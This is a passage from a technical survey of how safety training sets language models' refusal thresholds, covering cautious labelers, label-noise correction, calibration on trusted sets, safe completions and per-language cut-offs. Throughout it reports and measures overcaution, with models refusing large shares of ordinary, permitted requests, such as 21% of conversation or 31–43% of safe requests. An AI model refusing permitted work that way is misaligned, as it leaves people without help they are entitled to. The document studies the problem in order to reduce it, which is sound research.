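These cases are extreme, though the mechanism does not depend on the size of the effect. Released assistants do not refuse nearly every math problem, and searching for phrases such as "I cannot" is a crude way to detect refusals. Even the better-trained model refused 21% of ordinary conversation, compared with 5% before any safety training.

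The trigger account is compatible with models encoding harmfulness and refusal separately. A model might represent a math problem as harmless but still refuse it because of cues in the wording. Its refusals would then discriminate poorly between safe and unsafe requests, even though its internal states contained the information needed to tell them apart. Laubrock's models showed the same pattern, with good probe results but bad answers. A weak labeler that reacts to alarming words could plausibly produce this pattern in a strong student. The student would keep its own representation of harm but learn from the labels to ignore it when deciding whether to refuse.

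### Why finished models do not reveal where a threshold came from

Threshold and discrimination can vary separately in released models. But measuring a finished model can't show what set its threshold, because very different training histories can lead to the same refusals and the same value of c. Suppose a model has c = −0.5. Its labelers may have been cautious, or they may have been neutral but the training data had too many good refusals, as happened with OpenAI's first model. The developer may have decided that misses are worse than false refusals and trained the model accordingly. Chance may also have contributed, as it did in Laubrock's runs with random labels.

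Changing the prompt shows that the threshold can still move after training, but it doesn't show what set the threshold initially, so it can't separate these explanations. Comparing models doesn't help much either. Gupta and Tanwisuth's 13 models differ in size, training data, labelers and policy all at once, and the labelers' hit and false alarm rates are not available to compare with the models' rates.

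One pair of models in that study comes close to a before-and-after comparison. Llama-3.3-70B had a d′ of 2.29. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by training that model on answers from its much larger R1, had a d′ of 0.98. It is unclear whether the distilled model inherited its lower d′ from R1, because Gupta and Tanwisuth did not test R1. They also limited the open models' answers to 512 tokens, which may have cut off the distilled model before its reasoning reached a refusal.

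Models such as OLMo and Apertus are better suited to this because their developers release a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Laubrock used these checkpoints to show that most of the change in authorship judgments came with supervised fine-tuning, not later stages. Measuring refusals in the same way would show at which stage c changes. To attribute that change to the labeler, a researcher would still have to vary the strictness of the labels, as in the decisive experiment outlined earlier.

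## Correcting the labeler's threshold during training

A developer who still has the weak labels can correct for the labeler's errors during training if those errors follow a known pattern. But the labels alone don't show whether the labeler is cautious or the requests are dangerous, so every correction needs trusted labels or an assumption about the errors.

### Putting the error rates into the loss

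The most direct correction is to measure the labeler's two error rates on a trusted set and build them into the training loss. If the student gives a request probability p of being unsafe, the cautious labeler should mark it unsafe with probability

q = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)p = 0.401 + 0.493p

Forward correction fits q, rather than p, to the labels. The loss is −ln(q) for an "unsafe" label and −ln(1 − q) for a "safe" one. If the labeler flags a type of request half the time, an ordinary student learns p = 0.50, while the corrected student learns p = 0.20. The corrected student still refuses when p is above one half. It is neutral because its p is now the true chance of harm.

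*From Weakly Supervised Learning to Biquality Learning* (2020) credits this method to Patrini, along with backward correction, which reweights the losses instead. Let U be the student's ordinary loss if the right label is "unsafe" and S its loss if the right label is "safe". For the cautious labeler, the corrected losses are

loss for an "unsafe" label = 1.22U − 0.22S

loss for a "safe" label = 1.81S − 0.81U

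These losses, averaged over the labeler's errors, equal the losses that correct labels would give. The negative weights make training less stable, and they grow in magnitude as the labeler gets worse. For the confused labeler, the weights are about 3 and −2.

*Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) estimates the error rates by first training an ordinary model on the weak labels. The estimate of ρ0 is the average probability this model gives to an "unsafe" label on trusted safe requests, and the estimate of ρ1 is the average probability it gives to a "safe" label on trusted unsafe requests. The final student then trains on the weak labels with the corrected loss and on the trusted labels with the ordinary loss.

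The trusted set can be small. If a developer estimates ρ0 by counting the cautious labeler's mistakes on 25 safe requests, the standard error is about 0.10. An estimate one standard error too low, 0.30 instead of 0.40, would make the student refuse at a 40% chance of harm. That is much closer to the neutral 50% than the 20% it would learn without correction.

For developers without trusted labels, Patrini's alternative is to use anchor points, which are examples that almost certainly belong to one class. This is risky with safety labels because a labeler makes the fewest mistakes on the clearest cases. The labeler with a fixed cut point flags only 7% of requests whose severity is two standard deviations below the average for safe requests. If a developer used that 7% as ρ0 and did the same at the other end of the scale, the student's c would move only from −1.00 to about −0.85.

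Knowing the exact error rates is not enough to correct the threshold if the errors are not class-conditional. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) lists class-conditional noise alongside other models in which the error rate varies from one example to the next, often rising near the boundary between the classes. A labeler with a fixed cut point makes this second kind of error, so forward correction with the labeler's true average rates does no better than the simpler rule in the theory section and leaves the student at c = −0.34.

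The correction does harm when the labeler reacts to alarming words. This labeler's average error rates are about the same as the cautious labeler's, so the corrected student refuses when the chance of an "unsafe" label is above 65%. Every alarmingly worded request is still above that threshold, but almost every plainly worded one is now below it. False refusals barely change, from 43% to 42%, while the share of unsafe requests the student refuses drops from about 95% to 78%.

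*Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) gives a version of the formula whose error rates depend on the input. A developer could use it to correct separately for the labeler's errors on alarmingly worded and plainly worded requests, but would need trusted labels for both kinds and would have to know that the wording caused the errors.

In studies of reinforcement learning, correction has worked in some cases and failed in others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifiers, the programs or models that mark a student's answers right or wrong during training. When a verifier rejected right answers because of their format, forward correction raised the student's score from 20.4 to 31.2. It failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. Only checking those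 labels again fixed them.

The correction also doesn't stop a large student from memorizing wrong labels. According to *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (2026), a corrected model can get worse late in training even when the error rates are exact.

### Modeling each annotator

When several people label each request, their disagreements carry information about their error rates. Dawid and Skene published the classic way to use it in 1979. Their method starts from a rough consensus, such as the majority vote, and repeats two steps until the results settle:

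1. Estimate each annotator's hit and false alarm rates, treating the current consensus as the truth.
2. Recalculate the probability that each request is unsafe, weighting every vote by how informative those rates make it.

In 2010, Raykar and colleagues added a classifier to this loop, so the content of a request also helps determine its label. That same year, Welinder and colleagues gave each annotator a separate noise level and threshold, much as signal detection theory does.

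The weight of a vote is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. An "unsafe" vote from the cautious labeler adds ln(0.894/0.401) = 0.80 to the log odds of harm, and a "safe" vote subtracts ln(0.599/0.106) = 1.73. Suppose three annotators all have these rates, their errors are independent, and half of the requests are unsafe. Two "unsafe" votes and one "safe" vote then add up to −0.13, or a 47% chance of harm. A majority vote would label this request unsafe, and it would flag 35% of all safe requests. The weighted votes put the chance of harm above 50% only if all three annotators flag a request, which happens to 6% of safe ones. Requiring three flags misses more unsafe requests (29%, compared with 3% for a majority vote), but a student trained on the probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels ends up neutral.

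The method can therefore correct caution that all annotators share if their errors are independent, but it fails if they share a low cut point. For example, three annotators who judge severity perfectly and flag everything above 1 on the severity scale from earlier would never disagree, so the model would estimate their error rate as zero even though they flag 31% of safe requests.

Giving each annotator a separate threshold doesn't solve this. If annotator j flags a request of severity s with probability

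Φ((s − k_j)/σ_j)

then adding 2 to every severity and to every threshold k_j changes none of the probabilities. The votes show which annotators are stricter than others, but not whether all of them are too strict. In the DICES data, comparing the 104 raters with each other could not have shown that the group was permissive. It took the experts' labels to show that.

These models also treat disagreement as error. If most raters had called the chatbot's reply about the lynching tree safe, the model would have counted the flags from Black raters as false alarms.

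Language model judges are less independent of one another than human raters are. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Treating the nine votes as independent would greatly overstate the certainty of their consensus.

### Training on order or severity

A developer can also leave the threshold out of training and choose it afterwards. A ranking loss takes pairs of requests, one labeled unsafe and one labeled safe, and penalizes the student if it gives the one labeled safe a higher score. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the loss, so the student can't learn a threshold from it.

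When the cautious labeler marks an even mix of safe and unsafe requests, a random pair of one flagged and one passed request has a 59% chance of being in the right order, with the flagged request unsafe and the passed one safe. It has a 5% chance of being reversed. In the other 36% of pairs, both requests are safe or both are unsafe, so they favor neither order on average. The right order is therefore 54 percentage points more likely than the reverse, and this difference is the slope of the AUC formula in the theory section.

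Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* that a developer can minimize this ranking error without estimating the labeler's error rates. They prove a similar relation for a developer who has only an unlabeled pool and some requests known to be unsafe. The slope is then the share of safe requests in the pool, so if nine requests in ten are safe, treating the whole pool as safe shrinks the differences in ranking error between models by only a tenth.

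Both results are about the number of ranking mistakes, but training minimizes a smoother loss. That loss should be symmetric, for the reasons given earlier, but Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that a nonnegative symmetric loss can't be convex, which makes it harder to minimize. They propose a convex loss that is symmetric over only part of its range. No ranking loss helps if the labeler puts requests in the wrong order, as it does when it reacts to alarming words.

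Graded severity labels provide more information than pairs. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter moderation model to score requests from 0 to 100. A stronger language model supplied the training scores by following a written rubric. It assigned 69.9% of prompts to the same severity level, out of five, as human annotators did.

Moderators were tested on 2,000 prompts under strict, moderate and loose policies, with a cut-off for each policy chosen on separate data. The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe prompts a model flags and the share of its flags that are right.

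| Moderator | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every prompt | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

The first row is calculated from the share of unsafe prompts, not taken from the study. That share falls from 50% under the strict policy to 25% under the loose one, so part of every moderator's decline is due to the changing mix. Even so, Qwen3Guard nearly matches FlexGuard under the strict policy but is 11 points behind under the loose one. Its scores apparently separate harmless prompts from harmful ones well, but mildly harmful prompts from severe ones less well. LlamaGuard3's score under the strict policy is exactly what a moderator would get by flagging every prompt.

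Graded scores help only if they contain information that the yes-or-no labels don't. When Ding and colleagues trained on random scores generated from those labels, high for unsafe and low for safe, the average F1 on prompts was 64.6, about the same as the 64.3 from training on the labels themselves.

FlexGuard's training also reintroduces the original labeler's threshold. FlexGuard rescales each score to fit the yes-or-no label in the source data, so "safe" items score 0–40 and "unsafe" ones 40–100. This improved agreement with human annotators, so the source labels were useful on balance. But if a cautious labeler had flagged the question about killing a Python process, a raw score of 5 would become 43. If the labeler had missed a dangerous request with a raw score of 95, that score would become 38. The student would learn to rank the harmless question as more severe, and no later choice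 of cut-off could reverse that ranking.

### Filtering out unreliable labels

A developer can try to discard wrong labels instead of correcting them. *Trust Functions* uses a related dataset with known answers to train a small network that predicts, from a weak model's internal state, whether the model's label is right. The strong student then trains only on the labels this network rates most likely to be right. A 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% of chess puzzles after training on filtered labels from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, compared with 38.1% after training on unfiltered labels and 39.9% after training on the official solutions.

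The paper has no safety task, and it warns that selecting data this way could amplify the weak model's biases. The signal detection model can show what even a perfect filter would do. Suppose the filter removes every wrong label and no right ones, half of the requests are unsafe, and the student has d′ = 3. A student trained on correct labels for all requests would refuse 7% of safe requests.

| Labeler | Safe requests refused, no filter | Safe requests refused, perfect filter |
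|---|---|---|
| Cautious, random errors | 15% | 9% |
| Cautious, fixed cut point, noisy view | 31% | 10% |
| Cautious, fixed cut point, exact view | 31% | 31% |

In the last row, the filter achieves nothing, although every label it keeps is correct. The labeler flags everything above severity 1, so all its labels for safe requests in that region are wrong, and the filter discards them. The student sees only unsafe requests there and learns to refuse every request in the region. A noisy labeler passes some of the safe requests above its cut point, which gives the student a few correctly labeled safe examples.

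With yes-or-no labels, a developer who knows a label is wrong can simply flip it instead of discarding the request. Real filters are less certain which labels are wrong, and they tend to make the problem worse by favoring easy examples. The chess filter kept mostly easier puzzles, and in a test that aimed to keep the share of wrong labels below 10%, it discarded 84% of the data. A filter for safety labels would probably discard borderline requests first.

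Filters based on agreement don't need trusted labels. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to judge individual steps of biological reasoning. It favored labels for steps where several weak supervisors agreed with each other, both on the step itself and on similar steps. A model trained on only the 62% of labels that met both conditions scored about as well as one trained on all the labels.

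Filtering labels by agreement between supervisors can remove noise but not a bias they share. If several supervisors have the same cut point, they disagree most about requests near it and agree about those well above it, including safe ones. Keeping only unanimous labels therefore makes the data look cleaner without moving the cut point. Chan and colleagues' theory assumes that the reliability estimate equals the true chance that a label is right, which rules out this kind of bias. Their supervisors also had the correct final answer for each problem, an outside check that safety labelers usually lack.

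### Training the student to discriminate

Contrastive refinement changes how the student represents requests before it learns to refuse, whereas the methods above try to recover what the labels should have been. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, found that training a model to refuse harmful prompts also makes it more likely to refuse safe prompts that sound alarming. They attribute this to the model processing the two kinds of prompt similarly. When two prompts have similar gradients, a training step that makes the model refuse one also makes it more likely to refuse the other.

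They therefore added a stage before safety training. It uses 250 safe but alarming prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones. A loss applied at a middle layer pulls the model's representations of prompts of the same kind together and pushes those of the two kinds apart. Standard safety training follows, with 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts.

In the table, the false refusal rate is the average over four benchmarks of safe prompts that sound alarming. It excludes XSTest because the method trains on it. The estimates of d′ and c use the share of harmful prompts that received a safe answer as the hit rate.

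| Model and training | Harmful prompts answered safely | Safe prompts refused | Approximate d′ | Approximate c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, standard | 72% | 22.5% | 1.3 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, contrastive | 81% | 11.8% | 2.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 95% | 28.0% | 2.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive | 94% | 12.0% | 2.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, standard | 93% | 18.3% | 2.4 | −0.3 |
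| Llama-3-8B, contrastive | 91% | 8.5% | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Discrimination improved in all three models. In the two larger ones, the threshold also rose toward neutral, which accounts for part of the drop in false refusals. Adding the same XSTest prompts to ordinary safety training helped much less, with d′ at 1.5, 2.4 and 2.2, so the gain came mainly from contrasting the prompts rather than from the extra data. The extra stage somewhat reduced general knowledge, most clearly for Llama, whose accuracy on one science test fell from 45% to 39%.

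This method also depends on a labeler, because someone has to sort the prompts into two groups. XSTest's prompts are handwritten and checked by experts, which makes them a small trusted set. If a cautious labeler sorted the prompts, many safe ones that sound alarming would be put in the harmful group, and training would pull them closer to the truly harmful ones.

### Safe completions

OpenAI has moved away from the choice between answering and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the safety training for GPT-5, which rewards the model for giving as much help as the safety policy allows. Like the rule-based rewards described earlier, it grades the model's answer, not just the user's request. One grader scores helpfulness h from 0 to 1, another scores safety s from 0 (a severe violation) to 1 (full compliance), and the reward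 is

r = h × s

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars. Detailed instructions might score h = 1 and s = 0.2, for a reward of 0.2. A general overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6, and a polite refusal that suggests alternatives, with h = 0.4 and s = 1, gets 0.4, so the model learns to give the overview. These scores are invented, but the policy allows broad overviews of such methods.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with safe completions and one with refusals. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The remaining failures also tended to be less severe. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with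 42.7% for the older, refusal-trained o3, though those two models differ in many other ways.

A threshold remains, but it now applies to how much detail an answer may contain. The policy forbids answers that give "meaningful facilitation" of harm, and a grader must decide where that begins. If a cautious grader scored the overview of car theft at s = 0.5, the overview's reward would fall to 0.3, below the refusal's 0.4, and the model would learn to refuse again. With a slightly less cautious grader, the model would still answer but say less, and a count of refusals would not show the change. The policy also keeps a threshold for intent. If a user clearly states a wish to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even information it would otherwise provide.

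The published results don't give d′ or c, because they report only the safety of answers and the helpfulness of the safe ones. But the first stage of training teaches three kinds of response (a full answer, a limited answer and a refusal), which imply two cut-offs on the same scale of evidence. A researcher could use requests graded by severity to find where the model stops answering in full and where it stops answering at all. Repeating this for models trained with stricter and more lenient graders would show whether a grader's caution shifts both cut-offs or only one.

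## Resetting the threshold after training

A developer can change how cautious a trained model is without retraining it. This is easiest with a safety classifier that scores each request, because the developer only has to change the score above which requests are refused. The hard part is choosing that score.

### Choosing a cut-off on a trusted set

A student trained on weak labels estimates the chance of an "unsafe" label, so its neutral cut-off may be far from 0.5. The theory section describes two students of the cautious labeler, both with d′ = 3. Their neutral cut-offs are about 0.65 if the labeler's errors were random and about 0.72, or Φ(2/3.46), if the labeler applied a fixed cut point to noisy readings.

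One set of labels isn't enough to tell which case applies, and a wrong guess causes avoidable errors. With a cut-off of 0.72, the student trained by the labeler that errs at random misses 9.6% of unsafe requests instead of 6.7%. The other student still refuses too many safe requests if its cut-off is 0.65.

The developer therefore has to measure the right cut-off on a trusted set. This means scoring every request in the set, trying each possible cut-off, and keeping the one with the lowest

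expected harm = π × M × miss rate + (1 − π) × false refusal rate

Here π is the share of unsafe requests in real traffic, and M is the number of false refusals that are as bad as one miss. The trusted set can contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests, because π corrects for the difference from real traffic.

Suppose one request in ten is unsafe and a miss is twenty times as bad as a false refusal. The student's best cut-off is about 0.55 if the labeler's errors were random and 0.66 if the labeler had a fixed cut point. Per 1,000 requests, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to the best value lowers total harm from about 184 to 175 for the student of the randomly erring labeler, and from 290 to 175 for the student of the labeler with a fixed cut point. Both students reach the same total because training damaged neither one's ranking of requests.

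To estimate a false refusal rate of 6.7%, the developer needs about 156 safe requests for a standard error of two percentage points (0.067 × 0.933 / 0.02² ≈ 156), or about 625 for a standard error of one point. Estimating the miss rate takes a similar number of unsafe requests. The developer should also check the chosen cut-off on fresh requests, because when many cut-offs are tried on one set, the best one's performance is partly luck.

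Many studies choose the cut-off with the highest F1 instead of stating how bad each kind of error is. F1 ignores correct acceptances, so it can be highest when everything is flagged, as seems to have happened with LlamaGuard3 in the tests by Ding and colleagues. They also took FlexGuard's cut-offs directly from the written severity rubric, without tuning. Its average F1 on prompts was 80.3, compared with 81.8 after tuning, so a well-defined scale can partly make up for a missing trusted set.

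### Setting a limit on one kind of error

Some developers would rather promise a limit on the false refusal rate. *ConformalGuard* (2026) does this with conformal calibration, which needs only safe examples. For a 5% limit and 99 trusted safe requests, the rule is to refuse a new request only if at most four of the 99 score as high or higher. On average, this keeps false refusals within the limit for any score distribution, as long as new safe requests resemble the trusted ones.

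The method doesn't improve a classifier's ability to tell safe from unsafe, so a tighter limit on false positives means more misses. For a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, it lowered the false positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% but also reduced recall by 6.3 percentage points. *ConformalGuard* advises developers to reject a classifier if the required limit makes recall unacceptably low, and to recalibrate after any change to the model or prompt.

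*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) instead limits the share of accepted items that are actually harmful. It compares three ways to set the cut-off for a limit of, say, 5%:

- The naive rule accepts anything with a predicted risk below 5%, which assumes that the scores are exact probabilities.
- The empirical rule picks the cut-off with the fewest false positives among those that meet the limit on the calibration set.
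- The certified rule also requires a statistical test, with a 10% error level, to show that the true share is within the limit.

The naive rule fails with weak labels. If the cautious labeler's errors are random, its student never gives a score below 0.40, so a 5% limit would make the student refuse everything. The certified rule is safer but needs more data: an exact binomial test requires at least 45 accepted requests, even if all of them are safe. The calibration requests must also have the same mix of safe and unsafe requests as real traffic. For a neutral student with d′ = 3, the harmful share of accepted requests is 6.7% when half of all requests are unsafe, but only 0.8% when one in ten is.

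*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) shows that a limit on false rejections set using a small sample can be exceeded on new data. Cut-offs chosen on 40 to 140 examples to keep false rejections at or below 5% later produced rates of 1.3% to 5.8%. On one task, two models had similar AUCs, but the one with an AUC of 0.865 detected 33.9% of the cases it should have rejected, while the one with 0.846 detected 45.0%. AUC averages over all cut-offs, so a developer who plans to use a strict cut-off should compare models at that cut-off.

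Moving the cut-off also works only if the model gives intermediate scores. If nearly every score is 0 or 1, moving the cut-off between them changes almost nothing. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes a moderation model designed to produce smooth scores instead of ones that bunch at the extremes. Averaging repeated runs can also help, as it did for GPT-4o in *ConformalGuard*. A single run had unacceptably low recall at the required limit, while the average of three runs reached 73% recall with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

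### When the share of unsafe requests changes

A model trained on an even mix of requests will overestimate the chance of harm if only one request in ten from the public is unsafe. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, correct this with Bayes' rule. If the old share of unsafe requests is π₀ and the new share is π₁, then

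new odds of harm = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

If the share of harmful requests falls from one in two to one in ten, the odds that a given request is harmful fall by a factor of nine. A request with an estimated 50% chance of harm now has a 10% chance, and one with an estimated 90% chance now has a 50% chance. The developer then applies the costs to these corrected probabilities. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false refusal, the two changes cancel and the cut-off on the original estimates stays at 50%.

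The new share is often unknown, but the model's own flags can reveal it:

share unsafe = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

For example, suppose a student flags 97.5% of unsafe requests and 14.9% of safe ones. If it flags 23% of new traffic, the formula gives an unsafe share of about 10%.

Saerens and colleagues prefer a method that uses the full probabilities. It takes a class's share of the training data as its first estimate, corrects every prediction using that estimate, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. They tested it on artificial data with a network trained on two equally common classes. When the true share of one class fell to 10%, the method estimated 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true share would have given 94.0%. When the share had not changed, the correction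 lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

This works only if the original probabilities are accurate, which those of modern neural networks often aren't. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that the usual fix, dividing all the model's scores by a constant, can leave a systematic lean toward some classes. Adding a correction for each class gave better results. With two classes, this amounts to

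calibrated log odds = a × original log odds + b

where the developer fits a and b on labeled data. The term b shifts every request toward "safe" or "unsafe", much as a change of threshold would.

For a student of a cautious labeler, these labels must come from a trusted set. Suppose the developer instead treats the student's raw scores as chances of harm. About 15% of the requests that the randomly erring labeler marks "safe" are unsafe. If only 10% of new traffic is unsafe, that traffic looks even safer than the requests marked "safe" in training. With enough data, the repeated correction then estimates that no requests are unsafe, and the student stops refusing requests.

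The correction also assumes that safe and unsafe requests each look the same as before, and only their proportions change. If attackers start disguising their requests, the unsafe curve moves closer to the safe one. The developer then needs new trusted labels.

### Models that answer in text

A chat model usually gives a reply without a score. A system prompt can shift its refusal threshold, but the shift was only moderate in Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests. A developer who controls the model can adjust the threshold more precisely by changing how likely the model is to begin a refusal.

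Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama 3 8B to begin every reply with a marker showing whether it is a refusal or an answer. The developer can use the refusal marker's probability as a score and insert the marker whenever the score is above a threshold T, or can add a bias b to the marker's log odds. If the model picks the likelier marker after the bias is added, the two methods are equivalent, with T = 1/(1 + e^b). Lowering T from 0.5 to 0.1 is the same as adding a bias of about 2.2.

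The test used 1,000 requests that the model should decline and 379 similar ones that it should answer. The requests it should decline fall into five categories, only one of which concerns safety. The others include incomplete questions and requests for the model's personal opinions. In one version of the model, each category had its own refusal marker. The estimates of d′ and c below weight the five categories equally.

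| Setting | Refused when it should decline | Refused when it should answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refusal marker, default | 90.8% | 13.3% | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| One refusal marker, T = 0.1 | 94.4% | 22.8% | 2.3 | −0.4 |
| Five refusal markers, default | 88.8% | 11.6% | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Five refusal markers, T = 0.1 for two of them | 92.3% | 11.9% | 2.6 | −0.1 |

With one marker, lowering the threshold made the model more cautious and left d′ almost unchanged. With five, Jain and colleagues lowered the threshold only for the two categories of request that the model most often failed to decline. Correct refusals rose about as much as with one marker, and false refusals hardly rose. They used the test requests to choose these thresholds, so the advantage is probably somewhat overstated. The result still supports the earlier suggestion that one model can have several thresholds and that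 a developer should correct each separately.

The marker does not fully control the reply. A language model judge classified 14% of the replies that began with the answer marker as refusals. In a separate experiment on questions about dates and recent events, the false refusal rate did not fall below about 35% at any threshold, because the model had already learned from ordinary training data to refuse some questions. Developers should therefore measure the replies as well as the markers.

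*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) builds on the observation that even when a model refuses, words that would begin an answer often remain among its likely choices. It adjusts the probability of refusal words separately for each request instead of applying one fixed bias. A developer without access to word probabilities could use a method like *RISA* (2026), in which a separate verifier checks the request after the model has replied. The system replaces the reply only if strong evidence from the verifier contradicts it, and has separate thresholds for allowing and refusing. Because the verifier is a second judge, it may make the system better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones as well as change the threshold. However, using the original weak labeler as the verifier would bring back that labeler's caution.

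### What fifty labeled examples can do

Dong and colleagues tested how few labels are needed to choose a correction. They used 50 labeled examples from a benchmark to measure whether a model was too reluctant or too ready to act, then chose the adjustment that brought the criterion, c, closest to zero without changing sensitivity, d′, by more than a quarter. If c was smaller than its margin of error, they made no change. They tried both steering, which had shifted the criterion in their distillation experiments, and a simple bias on the answer word.

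| Method | Model–benchmark pairs | Better | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering every model toward acting | 25 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| Steering chosen from 50 examples | 25 | 5 | 19 | 1 |
| Answer-word bias chosen from 50 examples | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

The simple bias did at least as well as steering on 19 of the 20 pairs where both were possible. With 100 examples, steering improved eight pairs instead of five. Most pairs showed no clear improvement, so the labels helped mainly by preventing harmful changes.

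Fifty examples give only a rough estimate of a threshold. For a nearly neutral student with d′ = 3, estimating c from 25 safe and 25 unsafe requests gives a standard error of about 0.27. That is enough to recognize a student with c = −1 as too cautious, but not to distinguish c = −0.3 from neutral. Dong and colleagues aimed for c = 0, which is the right target only when β is 1. A safety developer who considers one kind of error worse than the other could use the same procedure with a different target.

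### One cut-off for every language

Developers often choose a cut-off on English requests and then apply it to every language. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested this with 25 models that give a probability for each answer option. They set each model's cut-off so that 95% of the English answers it accepted were right. At the same cut-off, only 90% of accepted Tamil answers were right, so the error rate doubled.

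Accuracy outside English fell by 3.5 percentage points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8. The mismatch was larger on questions about content safety, where accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. The same confidence score can therefore correspond to different accuracy in different languages. But these cut-offs apply to a model's confidence in any answer, not to evidence of harm, so the results don't show whether a refusal model would become more cautious or more permissive in Tamil.

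Setting a new cut-off for each language largely fixed the error rate. With 50 labeled examples per language, 93.7% of accepted answers were right, and with 200, 94.7% were. But to get back to 95%, the models had to accept far fewer answers, 60% in Tamil compared with 85% in English. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones had also fallen in Tamil, from 0.895 to 0.853, and changing the cut-off can't fix that.

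Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, reached a similar conclusion with three commercial systems and 51 languages. They asked each system to identify what users wanted from a voice assistant, and accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.9. Even among requests that a system classified correctly in both English and another language, the share that passed this cut-off was on average 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points higher in English. When they gave each language its own cut-off for a 5% error rate, the share of requests accepted was still 17 to 19 points higher in English than the average for the other languages.

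Translating requests into English before classifying them nearly closed the gap at 0.9, but results were still better for English at the 5% error rate. A developer who sees more false refusals in one language should therefore first try a separate cut-off for that language, but may also need better training data in it.

### Separating a bad threshold from poor discrimination

The same question arises for any model that makes too many mistakes. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) offer a way to divide up the errors. They asked five speech models to name the emotion in a recording from four options, and compared three kinds of accuracy. The table shows the results for three of the models on one set of recordings.

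| Model | The model's own answers | Best simple rule applied to its option scores | Classifier trained on its internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 70% | 90% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 53% | 73% | 87% |
| Phi-4-MM | 28% | 35% | 72% |

Qwen2-Audio's scores contained most of the information it needed, but it turned them into answers badly. Phi-4-MM's scores contained little of the information in its internal state, so even the best rule for turning scores into answers left it wrong almost two thirds of the time.

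Peng and Nuchged also tried a correction that needs no labels. Assuming that all four emotions are equally common, it raises the scores of options the model favors too little and lowers the scores of those it favors too much. It recovered between 27% and 87% of the gap between a model's answers and the best rule, but it cannot recover information missing from the scores. On safety data, it would need the true share of unsafe requests, for the same reason that Burns and colleagues' confidence loss does.

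With only two options, such as "safe" and "unsafe", the rule has just one difference between scores to work with, so the best it can do is move the threshold. This gives a simple test for a student model:

1. On a trusted set, measure the misses and false refusals at the current cut-off, and weight them by cost.
2. Try every other cut-off and find the lowest cost. The saving is the part of the problem that comes from the threshold.
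3. Compare what remains with the cost of a similar model trained on correct labels. That difference comes from poor discrimination.

If moving the cut-off trades misses for false refusals but reduces total error little or not at all, the student is limited by its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. The table shows this test for three students, with both kinds of mistake weighted equally and equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests. A student trained on correct labels would have an average error of 6.7%.

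| Student | Safe requests refused | Unsafe requests missed | Average error now | Average error at the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned a fixed cut point, d′ = 3 | 31% | 1% | 15.7% | 6.7% |
| Copied the cautious labeler, d′ = 1.5 | 40% | 11% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Reacts to alarming words | 43% | 5% | 24.3% | 18.6% |

All three students refuse far too many safe requests, but resetting the threshold fully corrects only the one that learned a fixed threshold. It hardly helps the student that copied its labeler. For the student that reacts to alarming words, the best threshold reduces false refusals to 4% but misses a third of unsafe requests, which most developers would find unacceptable.

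Before deciding that a student discriminates poorly, the developer should repeat the test within groups of requests, such as topics, languages or kinds of wording. The student that reacts to alarming words still ranks requests correctly within each group, with or without those words. With a separate threshold for each group, its average error falls to about 6%. It seemed to discriminate poorly because its original thresholds for the two groups were badly matched. This method works only if the developer has found the right groups and has enough trusted requests in each.

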